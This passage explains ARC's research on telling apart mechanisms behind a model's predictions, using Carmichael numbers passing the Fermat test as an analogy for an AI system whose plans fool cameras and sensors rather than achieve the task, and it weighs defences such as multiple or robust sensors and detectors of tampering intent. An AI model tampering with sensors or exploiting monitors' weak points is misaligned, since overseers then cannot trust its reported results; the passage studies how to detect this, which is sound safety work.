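Suppose someone asks an AI system for a large prime with some additional property and checks the answer only with the Fermat test. If the property is rare among primes but common among other numbers, the system may return a Carmichael number, which is not prime but can still pass the test. It passes for a different reason than a prime does, and the test doesn't show which reason applies. Similarly, a model might predict happy faces on camera without its calculation showing whether the people are real.

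Mathematicians have since found tests that separate primes from Carmichael numbers. ARC had no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms that people had no efficient way to distinguish. That is only weak evidence that none exists, because a counterexample is hard to search for without a precise definition of "distinct mechanisms". ARC estimated perhaps a 20% chance that all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable in a sense strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

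Cryptography gives another reason for doubt. According to the ARC researcher's later account, most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that its code gives no practical clue to how it works beyond what its inputs and outputs show. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, inspecting the finished network would not reveal how it works. ARC proposes observing the network during training and recording each new structure as it forms. That may help, but it requires access to the whole training process, which an operator who buys a finished model does not have.

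ARC's post on distinguishing mechanisms also considers what to do if some mechanisms are indistinguishable:

- Engineers could install many different sensors and study how each might fail, so that deceiving all of them is harder than doing the task. This is close to the use of protected sensors, except that the AI system may find a way to reach them that nobody expected.
- They could make sensors robust enough that a plan succeeds in tampering only if something in the system specifically aims at it. A detector could then look for that aim, although the part that proposes plans might also find such a plan without distinguishing it from an honest one.
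- They could check whether the model can answer ordinary questions about what is happening in the world. A model that predicts people's movements in detail but cannot distinguish a person from a false picture would be very strange, and engineers could watch for signs of this.

Better sensors are the most practical of these measures, because engineers can improve and test them without first defining a mechanism. If stronger sensors in the random-plan example reduced the share of plans that tamper successfully from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million, only about one accepted plan in 1,000 would be false, even against the cleverer thieves. But a system that learns to propose plans that look good may find the remaining weakness far more often than random search would.
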